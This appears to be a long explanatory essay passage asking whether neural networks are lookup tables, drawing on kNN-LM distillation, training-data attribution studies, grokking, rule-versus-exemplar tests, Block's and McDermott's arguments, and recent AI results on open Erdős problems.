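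A kNN-LM's store can be about a thousand times the size of the text it comes from. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the store for the 103-million-token Wikipedia text takes up nearly 500 GB, even with a small GPT-2 model. *MLP Memory* and *Memory Decoder* (2025) avoid this storage requirement by training a second network to produce the search's predictions without searching.

The researchers first run the search on the training text and record p_kNN for each context. The second network then learns to reproduce these probabilities. In the Norwegian example, ordinary training on a text that continues with "Oslo" treats "Oslo" as the only right answer. The imitating network also learns to give 0.6 to "Oslo" and 0.4 to "Bergen". *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), which applies the method to larger networks and collections, explains that the loss has two parts. One measures how far the network's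 probabilities are from the search's, and the other is the usual next-token loss, which keeps the network from straying too far from the actual text. After training, the network's output replaces p_kNN in the mixture, so the store is no longer needed.

*Memory Decoder* gives cases in which the imitating network assigns much higher probabilities than the main model to rare facts, such as the name "Jacobi" and the year "1906". The original search helped most with tokens like these. A network can therefore gain some of the benefits of lookup without access to the stored examples, so good recall of rare facts doesn't show that a model is using lookup.

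These networks were trained on the results of a nearest-neighbor search, which ordinary training does not provide, so their success does not show that ordinary language models imitate such a search. Training on those results may also explain why imitation succeeded where Khandelwal and colleagues' memorizing transformer failed. That transformer learned only which token followed each training context, whereas the imitating networks also learned what followed similar contexts, and so learned some of the generalization that came from the search's measure of similarity.

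*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains the memory network through the combined prediction it makes with the main model, and no longer uses the nearest-neighbor search's predictions as the target.

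## Whether predictions trace back to particular training examples

If neural networks answer by looking up stored examples, we should be able to identify the examples behind a given answer. Training-data attribution tries to do this by estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. An example can matter by stating the answer or by causing the model to give it. In a lookup table, the entry that contains an answer also causes it, so deleting that entry removes the answer. In neural networks, the examples that state an answer are often not the ones that cause the model to give it.

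### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, train again and compare the outputs. Doing this for every document in a language model's training set would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model. If training has reached the lowest point of the loss, deleting example z changes the weights by approximately

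H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. The dot product of this change with the output's gradient at a query gives the estimated change in the answer.

For example, the one-weight network f(x) = wx, trained on (1, 1) and (2, 1), settles at w = 0.6. The Hessian of the loss is 1² + 2² = 5.

| Deleted example | Estimated new weight | Actual weight after retraining |
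|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| (2, 1) | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The second estimate is poor because (2, 1) supplies four fifths of the Hessian, which the formula treats as unchanged by the deletion.

Large networks cause further problems. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that researchers rarely train networks all the way to a minimum, and that the loss often curves downward in some directions. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. Even the true effect of deleting one example is hard to measure, because it varies with the random choices made in each training run.

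### TracIn, a practical relative of the path kernel

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run itself. Each time training uses example z, the loss on the query z′ changes a little. TracIn adds up approximations of these changes:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′).

For squared error, each dot product equals the error on z times the error on z′ times the tangent kernel of the two inputs. This product is the corresponding term of Domingos's sum multiplied by the error on the query. Domingos's terms therefore add up to the change in the output, while TracIn's add up to approximately the fall in the query's loss. In practice, researchers compute the gradients only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

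To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, trained a network on the whole set, and ranked the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. This shows that TracIn can find unusual examples, but not that the network uses particular examples to classify new images.

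### An example's share and the effect of deleting it

In the earlier network trained on (1, 1) and (2, 2), the path-kernel formula attributes 2.4 of the output 3 to the example (2, 2), yet a network trained without that example also outputs 3.

Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first step adds 0.1 because of (1, 1) and 0.4 because of (2, 2), which makes the weight 0.5. If we leave (2, 2) out of this step only, the weight is 0.1. The errors on both examples are then larger, so the next step is larger, and the gap between the two runs shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. The gap keeps halving at every step. Ten steps after the first, it is about 0.0004, but the first step's contribution from (2, 2) to the final weight is still counted as 0.4.

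The same thing happens in larger networks, though the later steps need not cancel the omission so completely. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the approximate change in the query's loss from leaving z out of step s:

η ∇ℓ(w_T, z′)ᵀ [∏ₜ (I − ηHₜ)] ∇ℓ(wₛ, z),

where w_T is the final set of weights, I is the identity matrix, and the product runs over all later steps. In the one-weight network, each factor is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Neither TracIn nor the path-kernel sum contains this product. Deleting an example moves the weights onto a different path, which changes the errors on all the other examples and, outside the lazy regime, their tangent kernels as well. Every other term in the sum can therefore change.

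Deletion is the more relevant test of the lookup reading, which concerns what an answer depends on. Pruthi and colleagues see an advantage in measuring each example's share instead, because deleting one of two copies of an example may have no effect even though the pair matters. But a lookup table with duplicate entries would also give the same answer after losing one, so a fair deletion test has to remove every example that contains the answer.

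### Predicting the effect of removing data

Attribution scores should predict how a model's loss would change if part of its training set were removed. To check this, researchers retrain the model without various random groups of examples and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and actual losses rank the retrained models in the same order.

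In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) came close to this by giving each training example an adjustable weight and differentiating through every step of training to calculate how the final loss responds to that weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the result a metagradient. When they removed 1% of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions. Older methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. The high correlations apply to retraining with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, and each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

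*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a trained network is close to a kernel machine. It freezes the tangent kernel at the end of training, applies a standard formula for how deleting an example changes a logistic regression, and averages over several trained models. This takes far less computation than earlier methods of similar accuracy, which needed thousands of models. But a kernel frozen at the end of training doesn't include the path that training took.

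MAGIC accurately predicts the effect of removing training examples by adding up one number per example. A network need not be a lookup table for this to work, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, and Ilyas and Engstrom deliberately used training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data. When they removed as much as 20% of the data, the predictions became less accurate because the examples' effects no longer added up.

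Most attribution formulas also assume training with SGD, but language models are usually trained with variants of Adam. When Deng and colleagues accounted for the dynamics of AdamW, one such variant, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of omitting training examples rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for a GPT-2 model. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at a high learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at a low one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. Findings about which documents a language model relies on may therefore be unreliable when they are based on such estimates.

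### Texts that state a fact

Park and colleagues tested deletion directly with a small language model that they had fine-tuned on short encyclopedia texts. They chose 50 factual questions that the model answered correctly, removed three different sets of texts and retrained the model each time. Removing the texts that stated the facts lowered accuracy by 12%. Removing the texts ranked highest by BM25, a standard search formula based on the words a text shares with a query, lowered it by 10%. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 34%.

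The researchers suggest that the model may combine facts from several texts, or learn from a similar sentence about something else. For example, the sentence "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help a model learn to call a person from Korea "Korean".

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar gap at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) and searched all the passages for those behind 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, rescales gradients and then compares them. They measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step.

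| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The last column favors TrackStar, because comparing gradients calculates something close to the effect of one more training step. The column also measures the effect of adding a passage, not removing one. The individual passages are still informative. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. For a Dutch writer's native language, it was a text that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. The model may have guessed from a name or a place without having stored the fact. Supporting passages ranked higher as models grew and trained for longer, so Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that state the fact.

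Other comparisons of the two kinds of search gave different results. In *DATE-LM* (2025), BM25 found 78% of the supporting texts for a model with 1 billion weights, while the best gradient method found 23%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the fairer deletion test. They trained a GPT-2 model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times. To pass on a fact, the model had to choose the right answer from a list in three differently worded questions. It passed on 20.5% of the facts, about 660. For these facts, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both entities, along with sentences that named only one if that entity was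 fairly rare. A new model trained on the remaining text failed on 261 of these facts but still passed on about 400.

The surviving facts may come from sentences that the filters missed, or from guesses based on related information. The 261 lost facts depended on the removed text, but the influence estimates identified that text poorly. At most 26% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned both entities. With one method, 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris but not France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

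The same study also removed sentences with particular grammatical constructions. Influence functions recovered some constructions much better than facts, and up to 86% of the top sentences contained the right construction. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" because both require the pronoun to match "boy". So for grammar, the influential examples often share part of a pattern with the query rather than its exact form.

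### Factual questions and arithmetic

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. In the four models they studied, the patterns of influence varied greatly with size, and the most influential texts for larger models were related to the output more abstractly. Retraining the models would have taken too much computation, so they checked their estimates against a theoretical substitute.

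In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved calculating two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving linear equations.

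| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The researchers found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the documents. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

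This comparison alone does not rule out a memorized table of small sums, because "7 − 4 = 3" occurs in so many documents that no single document would need to matter much. Another of their results is stronger evidence against such a table. In three of the four combinations of model and task they examined, documents that influenced the response to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on responses to others of the same type with different numbers. An entry in a table of sums would help with only one of those questions, while a document that teaches a procedure could help with all of them. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, nor did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from the way the models laid out their steps.

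Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents their sample missed, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out fine-tuning data and the weights of the attention layers. Their evidence therefore favors a learned procedure for these tasks but does not identify the calculation the models perform.

### An algorithm inside a small network

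In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues identified the calculation that a one-layer transformer had learned to use for adding numbers modulo 113. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. After thousands of further passes through the same data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. This kind of delayed improvement is called grokking.

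By then, the network was treating numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let θ = 360° × k/113. The network represents a as cos θa and sin θa, does the same for b, and combines them using a trigonometric identity:

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb.

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos θ(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Adding the modulus to a + b turns the angle by a whole number of circles, so the scores stay the same. On a clock, where the modulus is 12 and k = 1, the numbers 8 and 7 are angles of 240° and 210°. They add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

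With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score for a reliable choice. The network therefore added the scores for five values of k, which made the right answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the network's output scores. Removing the parts that matched the five frequencies ruined its performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. They repeated these tests at different stages of training. Early on, the network could still answer the training pairs without the five frequencies, so it was relying on memorization. Later it could not, so it was by then calculating even the answers it had once memorized. The trigonometric method began to form well before accuracy on new pairs rose.

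A formula like Domingos's can still divide this network's output among the training pairs. But the trained network calculates that output using angles, and no step in the calculation selects a training pair.

### Tests for rules and exemplars

Most networks are too complicated to take apart in this way, so some researchers use behavioral tests adapted from psychology. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues designed one in 2022 to distinguish classification by rules from classification by exemplars. Suppose a learner sees a red circle from group A and a blue circle from group B, then has to classify a blue square. Now suppose it has also seen a red square from group A. The rule "blue things belong to B" puts the blue square in B in both cases. The table compares this rule with the context model, again with a factor of 0.2 for each difference.

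| Examples seen | Rule's probability of B | Context model's probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle (A), blue circle (B) | 100% | 83% |
| The same, plus red square (A) | 100% | 45% |

The extra example agrees with the rule, but because it has the same shape as the query, it makes an exemplar learner more likely to choose A. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks generalized more like exemplar learners.

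Stephanie Chan and colleagues applied a similar test to transformers in the same year. Transformers trained on artificial items behaved more like rule learners when they had learned the items in training, and more like exemplar learners when the items were in the prompt. But language models trained on ordinary text tended to follow rules even when the items were in the prompt, and larger models did so more strongly. Chan and colleagues suspected that the rule-like structure of language was responsible, and found that training on artificial data with such structure had a similar effect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also cites evidence that the complexity and diversity of the training data affect whether models learn shortcuts or systematic rules.

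These tests measure how a learner generalizes, so they don't show whether it stores examples. If the context model puts all its attention on color, so that a color difference multiplies similarity by 0.04 and shape doesn't matter, its probability of B with all three examples rises to 93%. It would then look like a rule learner, even though it still compares the query with every stored item.

### What many small influences mean

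We can't tell whether a model has learned a rule just from the fact that thousands of examples each have a small influence on its answer. Suppose a one-weight network trains on a thousand copies of the example (1, 10), each of which contributes 0.01 to the final weight of 10. The network then multiplies any input by 10. Kernel regression on the same examples also draws a thousandth of its answer from each one, but it returns 10 for every input.

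In Ruis and colleagues' study, individual documents mattered less for mathematical questions than for factual ones. But in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on the mathematical answers, so influence was not simply more spread out for reasoning. The researchers could not rule out noise as the cause.

It is more informative to ask what the influential examples have in common and what the model can still do without them. If the model loses a fact when the texts that state it are deleted, as happened for 261 of the Wikipedia facts, it depended on those texts as the lookup reading predicts, even though it kept no separate copies of them. If the same documents help with many questions that have different answers, as in the slope problems, the model has probably learned something general from them. A guess about a person's place of death based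 on a first name fits neither description well, because the model has not retrieved a record of the death, and the association between names and places is general but does not reliably give the answer.

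## Whether weighted comparison counts as a lookup table

Even if every trained network answers by a weighted comparison with its training examples, it could still differ from Block's conversation machine in the respects that made that machine unintelligent. People had worked out all of the machine's replies in advance, it only matched strings when it answered, and its tape grew exponentially with the length of the conversation.

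### Block's machine and a trained network

Block compared his machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. Every good move Jones makes comes from a grandmaster, so his play is no evidence of his own intelligence. A network that recites a newspaper article likewise repeats other people's work. The one-weight network that learned to multiply by 10 from the inputs 1, 2 and 4 was not repeating anyone's answer for the input 10, because nobody had given it one. Most of what a language model writes falls between these cases, because people wrote the text it learned from but usually not the particular reply.

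Block thought his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, so its string matching matters more than who wrote its replies. Calculating the path kernel takes far more computation than string matching, because it requires running the query through the network as it was at every stage of training. The comparison therefore includes everything the network computes, however complicated.

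The difference in size is just as large. With Block's figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, each extra sentence in a conversation multiplies the number of possible strings by 10¹⁵. A network uses the same weights however long the conversation is, although Millière and Buckner note that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

| Sentences in the conversation | Strings for Block's machine | Work for attention, relative to one sentence |
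|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 4 |
| 10 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 100 |
| 100 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10,000 |

The full path-kernel formula is much larger than the network, but its size depends on the length of training, not the length of the conversation.

Block discussed an objection based on size. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Their followers could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion, which would exclude Block's machine. Block answered that this definition supports his view, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He also found the definition ambiguous, because a method might avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it until after the conversation ends.

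Trained networks are therefore outside the class that Block described, but that does not make them intelligent. Kernel regression on three points is also outside it, because it is small and gives answers that nobody stored.

### A table made from an intelligent program

The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that even the giant table has to be unintelligent. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) starts by assuming that a program could model a person's mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. Programmers routinely use compilers that make a program faster without changing what it does, sometimes by working out results in advance.

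Suppose a program adds up the digits a user types. Given 7, 5 and 8, it stores 7, then 12, and finally prints 20. If the user can type at most three digits, a compiler could calculate every possible total beforehand and replace the program with a table of 1,110 entries, one of which maps 7, 5, 8 to 20. Looking up a total in the table requires no addition or running total. A table for up to six digits would need 1,111,110 entries.

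McDermott applied the same procedure to the model of a person. The compiler creates a branch for each possible opening remark and computes the model's reply. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour is up. The result is Block's table, with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branching points by McDermott's estimate. Her husband's name, which the original program may have stored in one place, appears in an enormous number of the table's replies. The behavior stays the same throughout the procedure, and McDermott could find no plausible point at which the intelligence would disappear. He concluded that we cannot dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

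A long series of small changes can remove something even if no single change does. In the example with digits, the finished table does no adding because the compiler has already done it all. McDermott's argument also seems to conflict with one of his own rules. He excluded any table that actors had produced by playing out every conversation, because it would only pass on the actors' thoughts. But to work out the replies in advance, the compiler has to carry out the model's steps for every conversation. If those steps amount to thinking, the table seems to pass on the model's thoughts in the same way. McDermott called the rewriting "perfectly mindless", which is true of the rules for rewriting but less obviously true of the steps they carry out.

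If McDermott is right, proving that a network is a lookup table would not prove that it is unintelligent. If he is wrong, it is probably because the thinking took place before the table was finished, and that objection would not apply to most of a network's answers, which nobody worked out beforehand. Training can also reverse what his compiler does, as it did when the small transformer replaced its memorized sums modulo 113 with a calculation.

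### Blending without understanding

Defenders of the lookup reading can give up the analogy with Block's machine and still argue that blending stored cases is not understanding. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made this kind of argument in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of language from their training data according to how likely the pieces are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. A model's ability to write new sentences does not refute this argument, because stitching pieces together can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

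Their main reason is that the models learn only from the form of language, without access to what the words refer to or what a speaker intends. This has little to do with lookup, because the same would be true of a program that extracted perfect grammatical rules from the same text. The kernel theorems therefore neither strengthen nor weaken the argument.

The AI researcher François Chollet suggested in 2023 that a language model is a store of programs. In his account, a prompt to rewrite a letter in the style of Shakespeare selects a program for imitating Shakespeare and gives it the letter as input. The model can also interpolate between stored programs to get new ones. Retrieving a program is different from retrieving an answer, because the program still has to be run, just as someone who remembers how to do long division still has to divide. Chollet argued that a model cannot handle a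 task that needs a program unlike those it stores. He wrote this before companies released models trained to work through problems in long chains of reasoning.

The usual evidence for this kind of limit is that networks fail on inputs far from their training data. The physicist Stephen Hsu connected these failures to Domingos's theorem in a blog post, also published in Machine Learning Times as *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* (2021). He wrote that a network is unlikely to do well on an input very different from all its training examples, as measured by the kernel, unless the process that generates the data is regular. In his Allen School interview, Domingos compared a trained model to a piece of cheese with holes where it fails. He expected the theorem to help researchers find the holes and decide where to collect more data.

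However, such failures are weak evidence about understanding, because a system that has learned an approximate rule can fail in the same way. Hsu's qualification also matters, since a network that has learned the regularity can give correct outputs for inputs far from its examples.

Hsu also remarked that similarity might be abstract enough to include Einstein's use of symmetry. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity begins with a magnet and an electrical conductor. Physicists explained the current one way when the magnet moved and another way when the conductor moved, even though the current was the same. Einstein treated these as a single case in which only the relative motion matters. We could say that he noticed a similarity, but the hard part was finding how the two cases were alike. If a network can learn similarities this abstract, calling it a similarity-based learner does not imply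 that it can do little, though Hsu's remark does not show that networks do learn them.

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the related mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. The argument is valid only if we add the premise that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability. It is plausible that nothing that only matches strings could be intelligent. Such a premise is much harder to defend for weighted comparison, which can multiply, fit a line by least squares or compute parity exactly.

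Millière and Buckner recommend treating the idea that a model is just a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, much as researchers on animal behavior start with the simplest explanation and try to refute it. In SCAN, one test they describe, a network must turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The test commands combine familiar words in ways that the training commands do not, so a table of whole training commands could not handle them. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations, but many later transformers achieved good to perfect accuracy, some with changes to their architecture or extra training data. They caution that these scores don't settle whether a network applies explicit rules to symbols or combines its vectors in some other way.

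### What "only interpolation" means

Critics often express the lookup reading mathematically by saying that networks only interpolate. If the input is a single number, interpolation means predicting at points between the smallest and largest training inputs. For inputs made of several numbers, the usual extension replaces this range with the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training inputs whose weights are not negative and add up to 1. The convex hull of three points on a plane is the triangle with those points as corners.

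In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that, by this definition, networks almost never interpolate when their inputs have more than about a hundred dimensions. The number of training examples needed to surround a typical new point grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also found that test images from standard collections lie outside the hull of the training images.

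A point can be inside the hull only if each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest training values for that coordinate. If there are 99 training examples and all the coordinates are independent random numbers, a new point has a 2% chance of having the smallest or largest of the 100 values in any given coordinate.

| Coordinates | Chance that all of them are within the training range |
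|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

The chance of being inside the hull is even lower, because the hull fills only part of this range. The table does not apply directly to real images, which are less random because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values.

This result refutes the claim that networks only interpolate, if interpolating means staying within the convex hull of the raw inputs. But it does not show that networks do more than lookup. A program that gives each new image the label of the nearest training image is purely a lookup method, and most of the images it labels also fall outside the hull.

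Critics may instead mean that networks interpolate among learned features. Millière and Buckner mention the well-known finding that in some models, the vector for "king" plus the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" is close to the vector for "queen". Suppose "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (4, 1). The result is then (4, 3), which lies outside the triangle formed by the three known words. No average of the three could reach it, because "man" has a negative weight, so this isn't interpolation under the strict definition. Millière and Buckner also use "interpolating" more loosely, for the flexible blending of vectors in a learned space, and suggest that it may explain why such models often seem more capable than systems built on rules and symbols. In this looser sense, saying that a network interpolates does not tell us which problems it will fail to solve.

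### Problems with no published answer

If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it cannot have copied the solution, but it is easy to be wrong about whether anyone has solved it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found published solutions that he himself had not known about.

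Bloom later helped build a more careful test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how he chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, favoring difficult and mathematically interesting ones. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each attempt may cost up to $300 and take up to 72 hours.

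According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems under these conditions, and four other models solved none. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours and proved another in 16. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released at once that month.

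Epoch AI knew of no proof of any of the problems in August, and the models it tested were trained on data from June or earlier. Astra therefore had no stored solution to retrieve, unless everyone had overlooked an existing proof, as happened in 2025. Lean also rules out arguments that only sound convincing, provided the formal statement matches the original problem.

A lookup table that proves new theorems is still logically possible because, as McDermott points out, one of all the possible tables contains a proof or a counterexample for any conjecture people care about. But nobody could deliberately fill in such a table without solving the problems first. Success on open problems therefore rules out a table of answers copied from human writing, which is the only kind that training data could supply.

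Astra succeeded partly because it could check its drafts in Lean and try again. But a checker alone does not find proofs. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, so the model has to choose promising steps. Newell and Simon thought this is how intelligence avoids an explosion of search.

These results don't rule out that Astra combined known methods. Epoch AI gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and their weights retain some of the text they were trained on. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that an earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Both were already known, but the connection between them was new. Mathematicians often make progress this way. If this counts as comparison with stored cases, then such comparison can produce original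 mathematics.

The unsolved problems also don't show where that ability ends. Epoch AI points out that writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a result that the ordinary version could cite. A model might therefore find the central idea of a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.
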